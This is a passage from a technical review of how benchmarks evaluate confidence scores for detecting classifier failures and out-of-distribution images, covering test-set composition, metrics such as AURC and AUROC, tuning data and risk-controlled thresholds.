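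A hospital might still prefer the maximum logit's result. Out of 1,000 renditions, softmax would accept about 529, with 41% of them misclassified, while the maximum logit would accept about 217, with 15% misclassified. These figures use only one threshold per score, so they don't show which score ranks the predictions better.

Averly and Chao also found that correct predictions on shifted images are easier to pick out when the classifier is more accurate on those images. Their metric, F1, exaggerates this trend because it rises with accuracy even without a confidence score. Accepting every image gives an F1 of $2a/(1+a)$ at accuracy $a$. On the renditions, that is 0.53 for the ResNet-50 and 0.75 for the CLIP network, which classifies 60.6% of them correctly. Softmax confidence raises F1 to 0.70 and 0.80, respectively. CLIP's higher F1 thus comes from its accuracy, since the confidence score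 adds less to it than to the ResNet-50's.

We also can't tell from accuracy on shifted images whether a score will detect the shift. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary photographs, softmax accepted 72% of the renditions with the ResNet-50 and 92% with CLIP. Averly and Chao interpret this as evidence that shifted images are harder to reject when the classifier is accurate on them. But with the vision transformer, which was more accurate on the renditions than the ResNet-50 (44.0%), softmax accepted only 54% of them.

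### Detecting a shift and detecting the errors it causes

The choice between the rules would matter less if scores that are good at detecting a shift were also good at detecting the resulting errors. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) suggests that they are. Its benchmark consists of twelve datasets, with ordinary images from ImageNet, and covers five types of shift: new classes, adversarial perturbations (small changes computed to mislead a network), computer-generated images, corruptions, and images with objects from several classes.

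No existing score did well on all five types. The table compares softmax with a Mahalanobis distance averaged over all layers of a vision transformer. The values are AUROCs for telling shifted images from ordinary ones, regardless of whether the classifier is right.

| Type of shift | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| New classes | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Adversarial perturbations | 0.58 | 0.86 |
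| Computer-generated images | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Corruptions | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Several classes in one picture | 0.72 | 0.26 |

For adversarial perturbations and corruptions, Guille-Escuret and colleagues also measured how well each score separates misclassified shifted images from correctly classified ordinary images. They found the relative performance of the methods "remarkably consistent" between the two tests, and inferred that there may be no need to sacrifice one aim for the other.

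Their published averages support this for adversarial perturbations but much less for corruptions. Across the 17 existing scores, the rank correlation between the two tests on adversarial images is 0.85 for the transformer and 0.88 for a ResNet-50. On corrupted images, it is 0.44 for the transformer and 0.67 for the ResNet-50. With the transformer, softmax ranks 15th at detecting corruption but 4th at detecting the errors that corruption causes.

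For example, the ResNet-50 still classified 56% of brightened photographs correctly. The Mahalanobis distance was slightly better than softmax at telling brightened photographs from ordinary ones (0.74 against 0.70), but softmax was much better at identifying the ones that the network got wrong (0.93 against 0.75). A score that gives high confidence to the brightened photographs the network classifies correctly will look worse at shift detection, because shift detection counts them as images that should get low confidence.

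Guille-Escuret and colleagues excluded the disputed images, shifted ones that the classifier got right, even from the second test. A score could therefore give all of these images very low confidence without changing its measured performance. On ordinary photographs, where the only task is to find the classifier's mistakes, the transformer's Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.89 for softmax.

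### When a detector makes the classifier worse

None of the scores in the last two comparisons changes the classifier's predictions. Other methods train the network to be uncertain about unrelated images, called auxiliary outliers. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, claim that such methods get better at detecting new classes partly by losing accuracy on shifted images of familiar ones.

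The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, and random noise was added to the test images. The last column of the table shows how many images from new classes a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the ordinary test images.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, noisy images | New-class images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no outliers in training | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
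| High entropy on outliers | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| High energy on outliers | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| POEM | 94.3% | 78.9% | 3.3% |
| DPN | 95.7% | 85.5% | 4.3% |
| DUL | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changes in most rows, so checking only that would miss a drop of up to 15 points on noisy images. Even the method from *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, which tries to balance the two aims, reached only 78.8% on noisy images.

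The likely cause is that noisy images of familiar classes resemble some of the outliers. A network that has learned to spread its probability over all classes for outliers may then do the same for a noisy frog. Zhang, Feng and colleagues derive a lower bound for the loss on shifted images:

$$\text{loss on shifted images}\ \ge\ C-\sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}\left[L-\log K\right]^{1/2}-2d.$$

Here $L$ is the detection loss on new-class images. It reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when the network gives all $K$ classes the same probability. The term $d$ measures how differently the network can behave on shifted and new-class images, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the trained network. As detection improves, $L$ falls and the bound rises.

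But the bound concerns cross-entropy, not accuracy. If a network lowers its probability for the right class from 0.9 to 0.4, its cross-entropy goes up, but the prediction stays correct as long as no other class exceeds 0.4. The bound also becomes useless when $d$ is large. The evidence for a loss of accuracy is therefore experimental, and the results vary a good deal. On ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, accuracy on noisy images was 74.8% with ordinary training and between 73.3% and 75.0% with existing outlier methods.

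The trade-off also depends on how much weight the outliers get in training. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with the energy method, the smallest weight cut the share of accepted new-class images from 20.6% to 14.7%, while the error rate on noisy images stayed at about 9.5%. The largest weight cut the share to 6.1% but raised the error rate to 24.4%. Zhang, Feng and colleagues' own method, DUL, tries to avoid the trade-off by marking outliers with a separate kind of uncertainty while holding the entropy of the class probabilities fixed.

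A full-spectrum AUROC alone can't reveal such a loss, because its labels stay the same however many shifted images the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a new training method reduced the number of correctly classified shifted images in the 300-image example from 50 to 35. A perfect detector would still reject 100 images under the second rule, but it would reject 175 under the third, leaving 125 correct predictions instead of 140.

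### Objections to failure labels

Failure labels depend on the classifier, so two teams can use the same images and have different failures to detect. ImageNet-A is an extreme case because its makers collected photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. In Averly and Chao's experiments, the ResNet-50 classified none of them correctly, while a large CLIP model got 70.7% right. A perfect failure detector would therefore reject every image for the ResNet-50 but only 29.3% for the CLIP model.

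This makes it risky to compare AUROC_f values from different papers, but not to compare several confidence scores for one classifier. The images and their true classes don't change, so anyone who has the classifier's predictions can recompute the labels.

Outlier labels avoid this problem, which makes them useful for measuring whether detectors of new classes improve from year to year. But a user can't learn from a fixed label whether a particular prediction is wrong. In the 300-image example, the first two rules count some or all of the 60 failures on familiar classes as images to accept.

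A harder objection is that people sometimes want to know about a shift even when the classifier is right. When a hospital installs an unfamiliar scanner, it hasn't measured the classifier's accuracy on the new images, and one correct diagnosis is little evidence that the next hundred will be correct. The radiologists would reasonably want a warning before they rely on the system. Guille-Escuret and colleagues give two other examples: a website may need to recognise computer-generated pictures however well it classifies them, and a security team may want to hear about an attack that failed.

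The hospital could receive one warning about the new scanner, check a sample of its scans and keep using a confidence score to decide which predictions need review. The system would not have to withhold every answer on the affected images. The image file often already identifies the scanner. Because the warning and the confidence score serve different purposes, a benchmark should grade them separately. If it counts every scan from the new machine as one to reject, a confidence score that is high for the correct diagnoses gets a worse grade than one that is low for every scan.

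Labeling a prediction as a failure also requires a clear correct answer, which some images lack. Guille-Escuret and colleagues imagine a system that looks for dangerous objects and receives a photograph of a knife next to a hat. The answer "hat" correctly describes part of the picture, but it would lead the system to call the scene safe. The benchmark's makers have to decide in advance whether that answer counts as a failure.

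## How should images of unknown classes be tested?

When a camera in a new valley photographs a species that was not in the training data, every label the classifier can give is wrong, so its confidence should be low whatever it predicts. Benchmark makers agree on this but disagree about which other images belong in the test.

A test set containing only images of unknown classes can't be used to compare confidence scores, because every prediction on it is a failure. AUROC_f can't be computed without correct predictions, and AURC would be 1 for every score. A benchmark therefore adds images that a good score should accept, usually from the i.i.d. test set. The classifier gets some of those wrong too, so the benchmark also needs a rule for handling these errors.

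### Mistakes on familiar classes

OOD detection studies usually count misclassified images of known classes as inliers. A benchmark can also count them as failures, like the images of new classes. Jaeger and colleagues instead drop them from the new-class test.

Suppose there are $n$ i.i.d. images, which the classifier gets right with accuracy $a$, and $m$ new-class images. Let $C$ be the chance that a correct i.i.d. prediction gets higher confidence than a new-class image, $W$ the chance that an i.i.d. mistake does, and $R$ the AUROC_f on the i.i.d. images alone. The AUROC under each treatment is then

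$$\text{inliers: } aC+(1-a)W,\qquad \text{dropped: } C,\qquad \text{failures: } \frac{mC+(1-a)nR}{m+(1-a)n}.$$

Under the usual practice, a score does better if $W$ is high, that is, if it assigns high confidence to the classifier's mistakes. For example, a test set might contain 100 i.i.d. images, 80 of them classified correctly, and 100 new-class images. A familiarity score ranks all i.i.d. images above all new-class images, while a correctness score ranks all correct predictions above all failures. Both rankings are otherwise random.

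| Treatment of the 20 mistakes | Familiarity score | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| Inliers | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Dropped | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Failures | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Jaeger and colleagues reject the first treatment because it rewards overconfidence, and the last because it dilutes a test meant to be about new classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also drop the mistakes, so that flagging ordinary errors does not improve a confidence score's result in the new-class test.

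Dropping misclassified i.i.d. images makes the two scores in the example tie, although only one of them can find a misclassified fox. A new-class result of this kind is therefore only useful alongside a result on the i.i.d. test set. Dropping mistakes can also make a poor classifier look better, because more of its difficult i.i.d. images are removed from the test. For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues report AURC for new classes as well as AUROC_f. Each dropped mistake raises the share of new-class images among those that remain, which makes AURC worse.

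### Held-out species in iWildCam

For iWildCam, Jaeger and colleagues trained on a random 60% of the classes and used the other 40% as new classes in testing. They ranked the confidence scores by AUROC, once counting the classifier's mistakes on known classes as inliers and once excluding them. The table shows their results for the vision transformer.

| Confidence score | Rank, mistakes as inliers | Rank, mistakes dropped | AUROC_f, mistakes dropped |
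|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 7 | 1 | 86.6% |
| Maximum logit | 4 | 2 | 86.5% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 8 | 3 | 86.1% |
| Dropout entropy | 3 | 4 | 85.3% |
| Dropout average entropy | 2 | 5 | 85.3% |
| Dropout disagreement | 6 | 6 | 84.8% |
| Dropout softmax | 5 | 7 | 84.5% |
| Dropout maximum logit | 1 | 8 | 84.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9 | 9 | 71.3% |

The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.07, so a score's rank in one barely predicts its rank in the other. The dropout scores give the clearest evidence, because all five come from the same network and are tested on the same mistakes. Among them, the maximum logit is best in the first order and worst in the second.

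A likely reason is that the maximum logit is bad at detecting ordinary mistakes. On the i.i.d. images of the full iWildCam dataset, its dropout version had an AUROC_f of 79.5%, while the other four dropout scores had between 84.4% and 84.7%. It gives many mistakes high confidence, which improves its result when the test counts those mistakes as inliers.

However, the top eight scores are within 2.2 percentage points of each other once the mistakes are removed, so a fall from first to eighth place could hardly matter to a wildlife survey.

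The choice of treatment matters less when the classifier makes few mistakes. The convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 classifies 94% of i.i.d. images correctly, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.97 when CIFAR-100 supplies the new classes. When the network is trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 supplies the new classes, its accuracy is only about 75% and the correlation is 0.44. With the transformer, which is 92% accurate on CIFAR-100, the correlation is 0.98.

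### File sizes set the mix

After the mistakes are dropped, the classifier's "accuracy" on the combined test set is

$$a'=\frac{an}{an+m}.$$

This number depends mainly on how many new-class images are in the test set. The CIFAR-10 classifier gets about 8,490 of its 9,000 i.i.d. test images right. Jaeger and colleagues add all 26,032 test images of SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, in one test and 10,000 images from TinyImageNet, a collection of small everyday photographs, in another. The table gives the results for the maximum softmax probability with the convolutional networks. The values for a perfect ranking come from the formula for the best achievable AURC.

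| Classifier | New-class images | "Accuracy" | AUROC_f | AURC × 1,000 | AURC × 1,000, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26,032 from SVHN | 24.6% | 95.8% | 429 | 409 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 from TinyImageNet | 45.9% | 96.9% | 198 | 184 |
| SVHN | 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 97.5% | 55 | 48 |

House numbers (SVHN) seem more than twice as hard as everyday photographs for the CIFAR-10 classifier, but nearly all of the difference comes from the number of images in each test set. The AURC of a perfect confidence score would also rise, from 184 to 409. Swapping the roles of CIFAR-10 and SVHN reduces the softmax AURC from 429 to 55, although softmax separates the two kinds of image about equally well in both directions.

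The mix matters less within one of these tests. When mistakes are removed, all the failures are new-class images, so adding more of the same kind doesn't systematically change AUROC_f. The ranking of confidence scores by AUGRC also stays the same if the scores share a classifier, but the ranking can change under AURC, which weights the failures differently. If mistakes count as failures, AUROC_f also depends on the mix, because $m$ then determines how much $R$ counts.

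The mix of known and unknown classes in the test set also determines how much credit a more accurate classifier gets. The network used for the Deep Gamblers reservation score classified 95.0% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary network. When the test includes house numbers, these accuracies fall to 24.7% and 24.6%. AURC still takes the classifier's accuracy into account, as Jaeger and colleagues intend, but the difference between the two networks then has very little effect.

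Holding out classes at random also causes a problem because some classes have more images than others. Jaeger and colleagues drew new classes for each of the five runs, and the draws seem to have differed between methods. On SVHN, four of the ten digits are held out as new classes. The convolutional network's "accuracy" in this test was 58.7% for plain softmax and 53.0% for dropout softmax. With all ten digits, both versions classify 96.1% of the i.i.d. images correctly, so the 5.7-point gap must come almost entirely from which digits were held out.

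This is enough to reverse the comparison. Dropout softmax had the better AUROC_f (94.6% against 93.9%) but the worse AURC (164 against 132). Even with a perfect ranking, its lower "accuracy" would have made its AURC about 33 higher, which explains the whole difference.

The transformer's iWildCam results have the same weakness. The "accuracy" was 49.1% for plain softmax and 61.1% for dropout softmax, and the AURC was 267 and 163 respectively. The dropout network would have needed about 60% more correct predictions to produce this difference on the same held-out classes, but with all the classes it was less accurate than the plain network. About a third of iWildCam's images are empty, so a draw that makes "empty" a new class greatly changes the mix of known and new-class images. Using the same draws for every method would have avoided this problem.

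### Which scores win in FD-Shifts

The next table lists the scores with the lowest AURC on new classes in FD-Shifts (2022). The first four rows cover semantic shifts (new classes in a similar context), and the others cover non-semantic shifts.

| Trained on | New-class images | Best with a convolutional network | Best with a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | held-out classes | dropout entropy, dropout average entropy | dropout entropy, average entropy and disagreement |
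| SVHN | held-out digits | softmax of a Deep Gamblers network with dropout | Mahalanobis distance |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | dropout softmax, with or without Deep Gamblers training | Mahalanobis distance |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | maximum logit, with or without dropout | Mahalanobis distance |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Deep Gamblers reservation | maximum logit |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence | dropout maximum logit |
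| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | dropout maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | dropout maximum logit | dropout maximum logit |

The maximum logit and the Mahalanobis distance usually lost to softmax under covariate shift, but they win 12 of the 14 non-semantic comparisons. Some of their leads are larger than they appear from the AURC values alone, because even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero. With the transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with TinyImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance has an AURC of 185 and softmax 208. A perfect ranking would have about 174, so the Mahalanobis distance is about 11 above the best possible result and softmax about 34.

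Jaeger and colleagues write that this superiority already vanishes on semantic new classes, except for the Mahalanobis distance on SVHN. In their results, however, the Mahalanobis distance also ranks first in both semantic tests between the CIFAR datasets, though it ranks last of the nine scores on iWildCam.

The transformer's pretraining may explain part of this pattern. The transformer had already been trained on ImageNet, which has many of the same everyday objects as CIFAR and contains all the TinyImageNet classes. Some of the "new" classes were therefore new only to the final training stage. iWildCam's night-time pictures of animals in vegetation look less like ImageNet, so the learned features may have been less useful for the Mahalanobis distance. The iWildCam result is probably more relevant to a team with its own cameras, despite the problem with the draws.

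Labels such as "semantic" and "far" also vary between benchmarks. Jaeger and colleagues call TinyImageNet a non-semantic shift for a CIFAR-100 classifier, while Li and colleagues put it in the near group with CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also removed 2,502 images from this group because they overlap with the familiar classes. The image counts in FD-Shifts imply that it includes all 10,000 TinyImageNet images, so some of the "failures" in that test may be correct predictions.

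### Separating a new class from a new style

An image of a house number differs from CIFAR's images of animals and vehicles in both its subject and its overall appearance. If a score flags it as unknown, we can't tell which difference the score detected. In a wildlife survey, an unknown species will appear in front of the same trees as the known ones, so a score that detects only differences in overall appearance could miss it.

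Open-set recognition, a field close to out-of-distribution detection, usually holds out some classes of a dataset and treats them as unknown, much as FD-Shifts does with iWildCam. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested methods from both fields on both kinds of benchmark and found that a method's performance on one kind correlates strongly with its performance on the other. They argue that the usual benchmarks mix up two problems, new classes and changes in the appearance of familiar classes, and propose a larger benchmark based on ImageNet with a separate part for each.

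Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images, was the best method on the standard benchmarks but did poorly on the larger one. Scores that depend on the magnitude of a network's features did consistently well. The maximum logit is one of these scores, which fits its success on new classes in FD-Shifts.

The part with new styles is less useful for failure detection because, unlike the part with new classes, it rewards a score for rejecting familiar animals even when the classifier names them correctly.

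### Ordering new classes by distance

In a November 2025 analysis, since revised, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measure how near or far test sets are instead of relying on judgement. They pass each dataset's images through CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and compute four distances from the training classes. Two compare the overall distributions of image features, one compares images with the average of the nearest class, and one compares images with text descriptions of the classes. A clustering algorithm then sorts the test sets into near, mid and far groups.

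The group that a set of new images falls into also depends on the training data. House numbers are in the mid group for classifiers trained on CIFAR but in the far group for those trained on TinyImageNet. Three versions of CLIP gave similar orders for all the distances except the one based on text.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on VGG-13 networks and fine-tuned vision transformers. They checked pairs of scores for significant differences in rank under AURC and AUGRC, and for each group reported the set of scores they couldn't distinguish from the best.

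| Test images | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| I.i.d., finding ordinary mistakes | softmax and other probability scores | softmax and other probability scores |
| Near new classes | energy, maximum logit | no single type of score |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | reconstruction error from kernel PCA |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

CTM compares an image's features with the class averages, fDBD uses the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, and NNGuide uses similar training images. Kernel PCA learns a compressed description of normal features, and a large reconstruction error means that an image doesn't fit that description. The residual score and ViM use a similar idea. With both networks, scores based on probabilities are best at finding ordinary mistakes, but scores based on features become more competitive as the new classes get more distant.

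Splitting the far images into mid and far groups reveals differences between scores that don't appear in a near/far division. For transformers trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores tie for best on the far group when there are only two groups. With three groups, only the kernel PCA score is in the top set for mid images, and only the residual score and ViM are in the top set for far images.

These exclusions are less certain than they look, because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not adjust the pairwise tests for the number of comparisons. When they adjusted them as a check, every top set kept its original members but could gain others. The grouping procedure also does not always produce three groups, and for ImageNet it finds only two. An image that is far from the training classes for CLIP may not be far from them for the classifier under test.

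A team can't use the table directly if it doesn't know which new classes its cameras will record. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore try to predict which scores will work well from the network alone. They measure how tightly the training images of each class cluster in the network's last layer, and how closely the class averages align with the classifier's weights. A model fitted to the VGG-13 results then uses these measurements to shortlist scores for a new network.

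On ResNet-18 networks, the best score on the shortlist came much closer to the best possible AUGRC than CTM, the strongest single score, did. Its average shortfall was 0.93 on near images and 0.50 on far ones, compared with 2.08 and 2.57 for CTM. But the shortlist has about eight of the 22 scores, and the comparison picks the best of them after seeing the results. Random shortlists of the same size had shortfalls of 1.46 on near images and 1.43 on far ones, so more than half of the improvement came from picking the best of several scores in this way. On fine-tuned transformers and ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlist did about as well as a random one.

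### Grading mistakes and new classes together

A deployed system has to catch both its mistakes on familiar classes and images of unknown classes. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that misclassification detection, open-set recognition and OOD detection are the same problem and should share a test. Their benchmark treats both the mistakes and the images of new classes as "unknowns" that a good confidence score must separate from correct predictions. Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, consistently did best, but every method in the benchmark worked well only for particular kinds of unknown.

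That result supports using more than one score, as Li and colleagues (March 2026) do by setting separate thresholds for familiarity and correctness. An image of a meerkat can fail the familiarity threshold even when the classifier gives it a softmax probability of 0.97, and an image of a fox that looks like a coyote can fail the softmax threshold. They evaluate such pairs of scores with two metrics, DS-F1 and DS-AURC (DS for "double scoring").

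DS-F1 combines precision and recall for each pair of thresholds:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct predictions accepted}}{\text{all predictions accepted}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct predictions accepted}}{\text{all i.i.d. images}}.$$

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds reaches. Because recall counts all i.i.d. images, including those the classifier gets wrong, DS-F1 also depends on accuracy. For a classifier with 77.3% accuracy, even perfect filtering gives a DS-F1 of only 87%.

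DS-AURC averages the selective risk over coverage, as AURC does, but defines coverage as the share of i.i.d. images that the system accepts. New-class images don't count towards coverage, although every accepted one counts as a failure in the risk. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, and DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk.

The table shows Li and colleagues' results for softmax alone and combined with a second score. The values are AURC or DS-AURC multiplied by 1,000, given for near new classes before the slash and for far ones after it.

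| Score | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | DeiT-B transformer on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 203 / 368 | 241 / 98 |
| With nearest-neighbour distance | 197 / 335 | 229 / 79 |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 202 / 355 | 226 / 77 |
| With ViM | 198 / 321 | 232 / 82 |
| With Gram (correlations between features) | 201 / 313 | 241 / 97 |

Gram alone has an AURC of 549 on the far images for CIFAR-100, but it is the best score to combine with softmax on those images. So a score that is useless for ranking all predictions can still remove some images that softmax misses. DS-F1 improves less, from 57.0% to 59.2% for this pair.

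Both metrics use the thresholds that work best on the test set itself, so even a second score made of random numbers might improve the result a little. A comparison with a random second score would show how much of the gain is real, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

They do report a test with thresholds from other data, chosen with CIFAR-10 as the new classes and then applied to MNIST, the handwritten digits. F1 was 24.4% for softmax, 24.9% for ReAct (which limits unusually large activations) and 26.0% for the pair. With the best thresholds for the test set, the three reached 27.2%, 30.3% and 31.9%. Adding a second score therefore helps even when the thresholds aren't tuned on the test set, but it raises F1 by at most 1.6 points, while choosing the thresholds on CIFAR-10 lowers the pair's F1 by 5.9 points.

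The number of new-class images also affects these metrics. For the CIFAR-100 network, far images appear much harder than near ones, with a softmax AURC of 368 compared with 203. Li and colleagues attribute this to limited progress on near images, but that would make the near images harder. The difference in group size is a likelier reason, since SVHN alone adds 26,032 images to the far group, while the near group has at most about 17,500. Softmax separates i.i.d. from new-class images about equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of 80.8% for near images and 79.3% for far ones.

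One supplementary result doesn't fit the definition. A prediction has to pass both thresholds, so it shouldn't matter which score is used for familiarity and which for correctness. But when Li and colleagues swap softmax and ViM, DS-AURC on the near images rises from 198 to 673. They conclude that ViM is a poor measure of correctness. It is more probable that the computation treated the two roles differently, for example by searching only thresholds that suit probabilities. The main results always use softmax for correctness, so this problem may not affect them.

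On the near images, better training helped more than adding a second score. SURE+, a training recipe that Li and colleagues built from several existing techniques, raised the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax alone, the SURE+ network had a DS-AURC of 173, lower than the ordinary network reached with any pair of scores.

### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

All the scores compared here use a network trained to tell known classes apart. *Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*, a position paper from the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, argues that refining such a network cannot make it a dependable detector of new classes. A classifier for cats and dogs learns only the features that separate cats from dogs. If an airplane has one of these features, the network may confidently call it a cat.

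According to the paper, uncertainty scores flag images that are hard to classify, and feature scores flag images that are far away in the network's features, but neither kind of image is necessarily unfamiliar. An ambiguous picture of a small dog, for example, is hard to classify but ordinary. The paper also finds that larger models, combined scores and training on outliers do not remove this mismatch. It doesn't present generative models as a simple solution, because they have their own fundamental limitations.

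The objection that softmax confidence reflects ambiguity rather than unfamiliarity is much weaker if the aim is failure detection. A classifier is likely to get an ambiguous picture of a dog wrong, so its confidence should be low whether or not the picture is unfamiliar. Softmax confidence is suited to detecting ordinary mistakes like this one, which is probably why it remains so hard to beat on them.

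The airplane is a serious problem under either aim, because the system would accept a wrong answer. If the network gives an airplane and a cat the same features, every score computed only from those features gives them the same confidence. Adding a second threshold doesn't help if both scores come from the same network. The high AUROC_f values for house numbers show that this happens rarely with some new classes, but we can't infer from them how often it will happen with the next one.

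The argument therefore concerns the limits of benchmarks more than the choice of score. A wildlife team could test its classifier on held-out species from its own cameras and get a useful estimate for similar animals. It would still not know how the score behaves when the few visible features of an animal, such as a striped tail behind a tree, are the ones the network uses to recognise a raccoon.

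## How do tuning data, thresholds and repeated runs affect the comparison?

A wildlife team that holds out some of its species can use them to test a finished confidence score, or use them earlier to choose the score's settings and threshold. Benchmark makers face the same choice with shifted data. Tuning on that data can adapt a method to the shift before the test, and the method may look better for that reason alone.

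### What the validation images reveal

Jaeger and colleagues tuned every method only on i.i.d. validation images, 1,000 of which they had removed from each i.i.d. test set. They tried Deep Gamblers payoffs between 2.2 and 20, and training with and without dropout. For the transformers, they trained one model at each of six learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.03 and kept the one with the lowest AURC on the validation images.

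These images contain no information about the shift, so selecting on them can't favour a network that handles it well. This is why the two Camelyon17 transformers were equally accurate on i.i.d. patches (99.6%) but differed widely in accuracy at the new hospital. The selection was also fragile, because a network with 99.6% accuracy makes about four mistakes on 1,000 patches, and the choice of learning rate may have depended on where those four fell in the confidence ranking.

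A separate shifted validation set, like those in WILDS, would have helped here. A team can use such a set to learn that a setting tends to fail at new hospitals, without seeing data from the test hospital. But the Camelyon17 validation set covers only one hospital, and Koh and colleagues' network was much more accurate there than at the test hospital.

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tune each method's settings on images of new classes that don't occur in the test. For the CIFAR classifiers, these are 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes. However, the remaining TinyImageNet classes form one of the test sets, so tuning can still adapt a method to the general look of that collection. The ImageNet benchmarks have the same overlap, because their 1,763 validation images come from a collection that also supplies test images.

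Tuning on the test shift itself gives a method the most information about that shift. According to Zhang and colleagues, several earlier papers did this, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. The result is the best the method could reach if someone already had labelled examples of the shift.

In Kalita and Singh's experiment with noisy images, described earlier, the combined score clearly beat ordinary confidence only when its training data included noise of some kind.

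Training images can also provide advance information, as the unrelated pictures used in Outlier Exposure do. Zhang and colleagues compared Outlier Exposure with more than 30 other methods on ResNet-18 networks. The table shows its AUROC for detecting new classes and its rank among all the methods.

| Familiar classes | Near new classes | Far new classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% (1st of 34) | 96.0% (3rd of 34) |
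| CIFAR-100 | 88.3% (1st of 34) | 81.4% (8th of 34) |
| ImageNet-200 | 84.8% (1st of 33) | 89.0% (21st of 33) |

The training outliers for the CIFAR networks came from 597 ImageNet classes that resemble the TinyImageNet pictures in the near group, though no class appears in both. Zhang and colleagues think this resemblance explains the near results. On the far images of ImageNet-200, Outlier Exposure did slightly worse than plain softmax (90.1%). These figures measure detection of new classes, not failures, but a failure detection benchmark could favour a method in the same way.

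### Choosing a threshold

AUROC_f and AURC cover all thresholds, but a deployed system needs a single threshold. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) criticize OOD studies for often setting a different threshold for each test set. They recommend choosing the threshold on i.i.d. images or a separate validation set and keeping it for every test.

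The false positive rate at 95% is a common metric, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found two versions of it in the literature under the same name. In one, the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, and it stays the same for every set of new images. In the other, the threshold is set so that the detector catches 95% of new images, so each set needs its own threshold.

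Geifman and El-Yaniv derive the threshold from a target error rate. The user chooses the highest acceptable selective risk, $r^*$, and a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding it, and supplies $m$ labelled images from the distribution that the system will face. Their procedure, selection with guaranteed risk, has five steps:

1. Sort the images by confidence and use the confidence of the middle one as a threshold.
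2. Count the $n$ images that this threshold accepts and the $k$ failures among them.
3. Compute an upper bound $b$ on the selective risk.
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, try a lower threshold, which accepts more images. Otherwise, try a higher one. Each new threshold halves the remaining range.
5. Stop after $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ rounds and report the last threshold with its bound.

The bound in step 3 is the solution of

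$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{\lceil\log_2 m\rceil}.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures among $n$ images if the true error rate is $b$. Any error rate above $b$ would make such a good result even less likely. The procedure divides $\delta$ by the number of rounds because every round is another chance to be lucky. (Strictly, this correction is too small, since each result also decides which threshold comes next, and so more thresholds are possible than there are rounds.)

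Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on a CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% accuracy. They used half of the 10,000 held-out images to set thresholds and the other half to check them, with $\delta=0.001$. For a target error rate of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the second half, and 0.92% of the accepted predictions were wrong. The error rate stayed below the reported bound for all six targets.

The reported bounds nevertheless look too small. For the 1% target, the threshold accepted about 3,911 of the 5,000 images used to set it, about 31 of which were failures. With these counts, the equation gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the paper reports 0.99%. A 1% guarantee at this $\delta$ would need a stricter threshold, which would accept fewer images.

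### What a shift does to the guarantee

Jaeger and colleagues applied this procedure to ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, with a target risk of 0.15. Thresholds set on the validation images kept the risk close to or below the target on the i.i.d. test set. As the corruption grew stronger, the risk rose above 0.15, first for the thresholds set with the largest values of $\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ produces a stricter threshold and leaves some margin below the target, but it does not measure how strong a shift that margin will cover.

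The guarantee can break even if the confidence score separates failures from correct predictions as well as before. Suppose a threshold accepts a share $c$ of the correct predictions and a share $w$ of the failures, and the classifier's error rate is $e$. Then

$$\text{selective risk}=\frac{e\,w}{e\,w+(1-e)\,c}.$$

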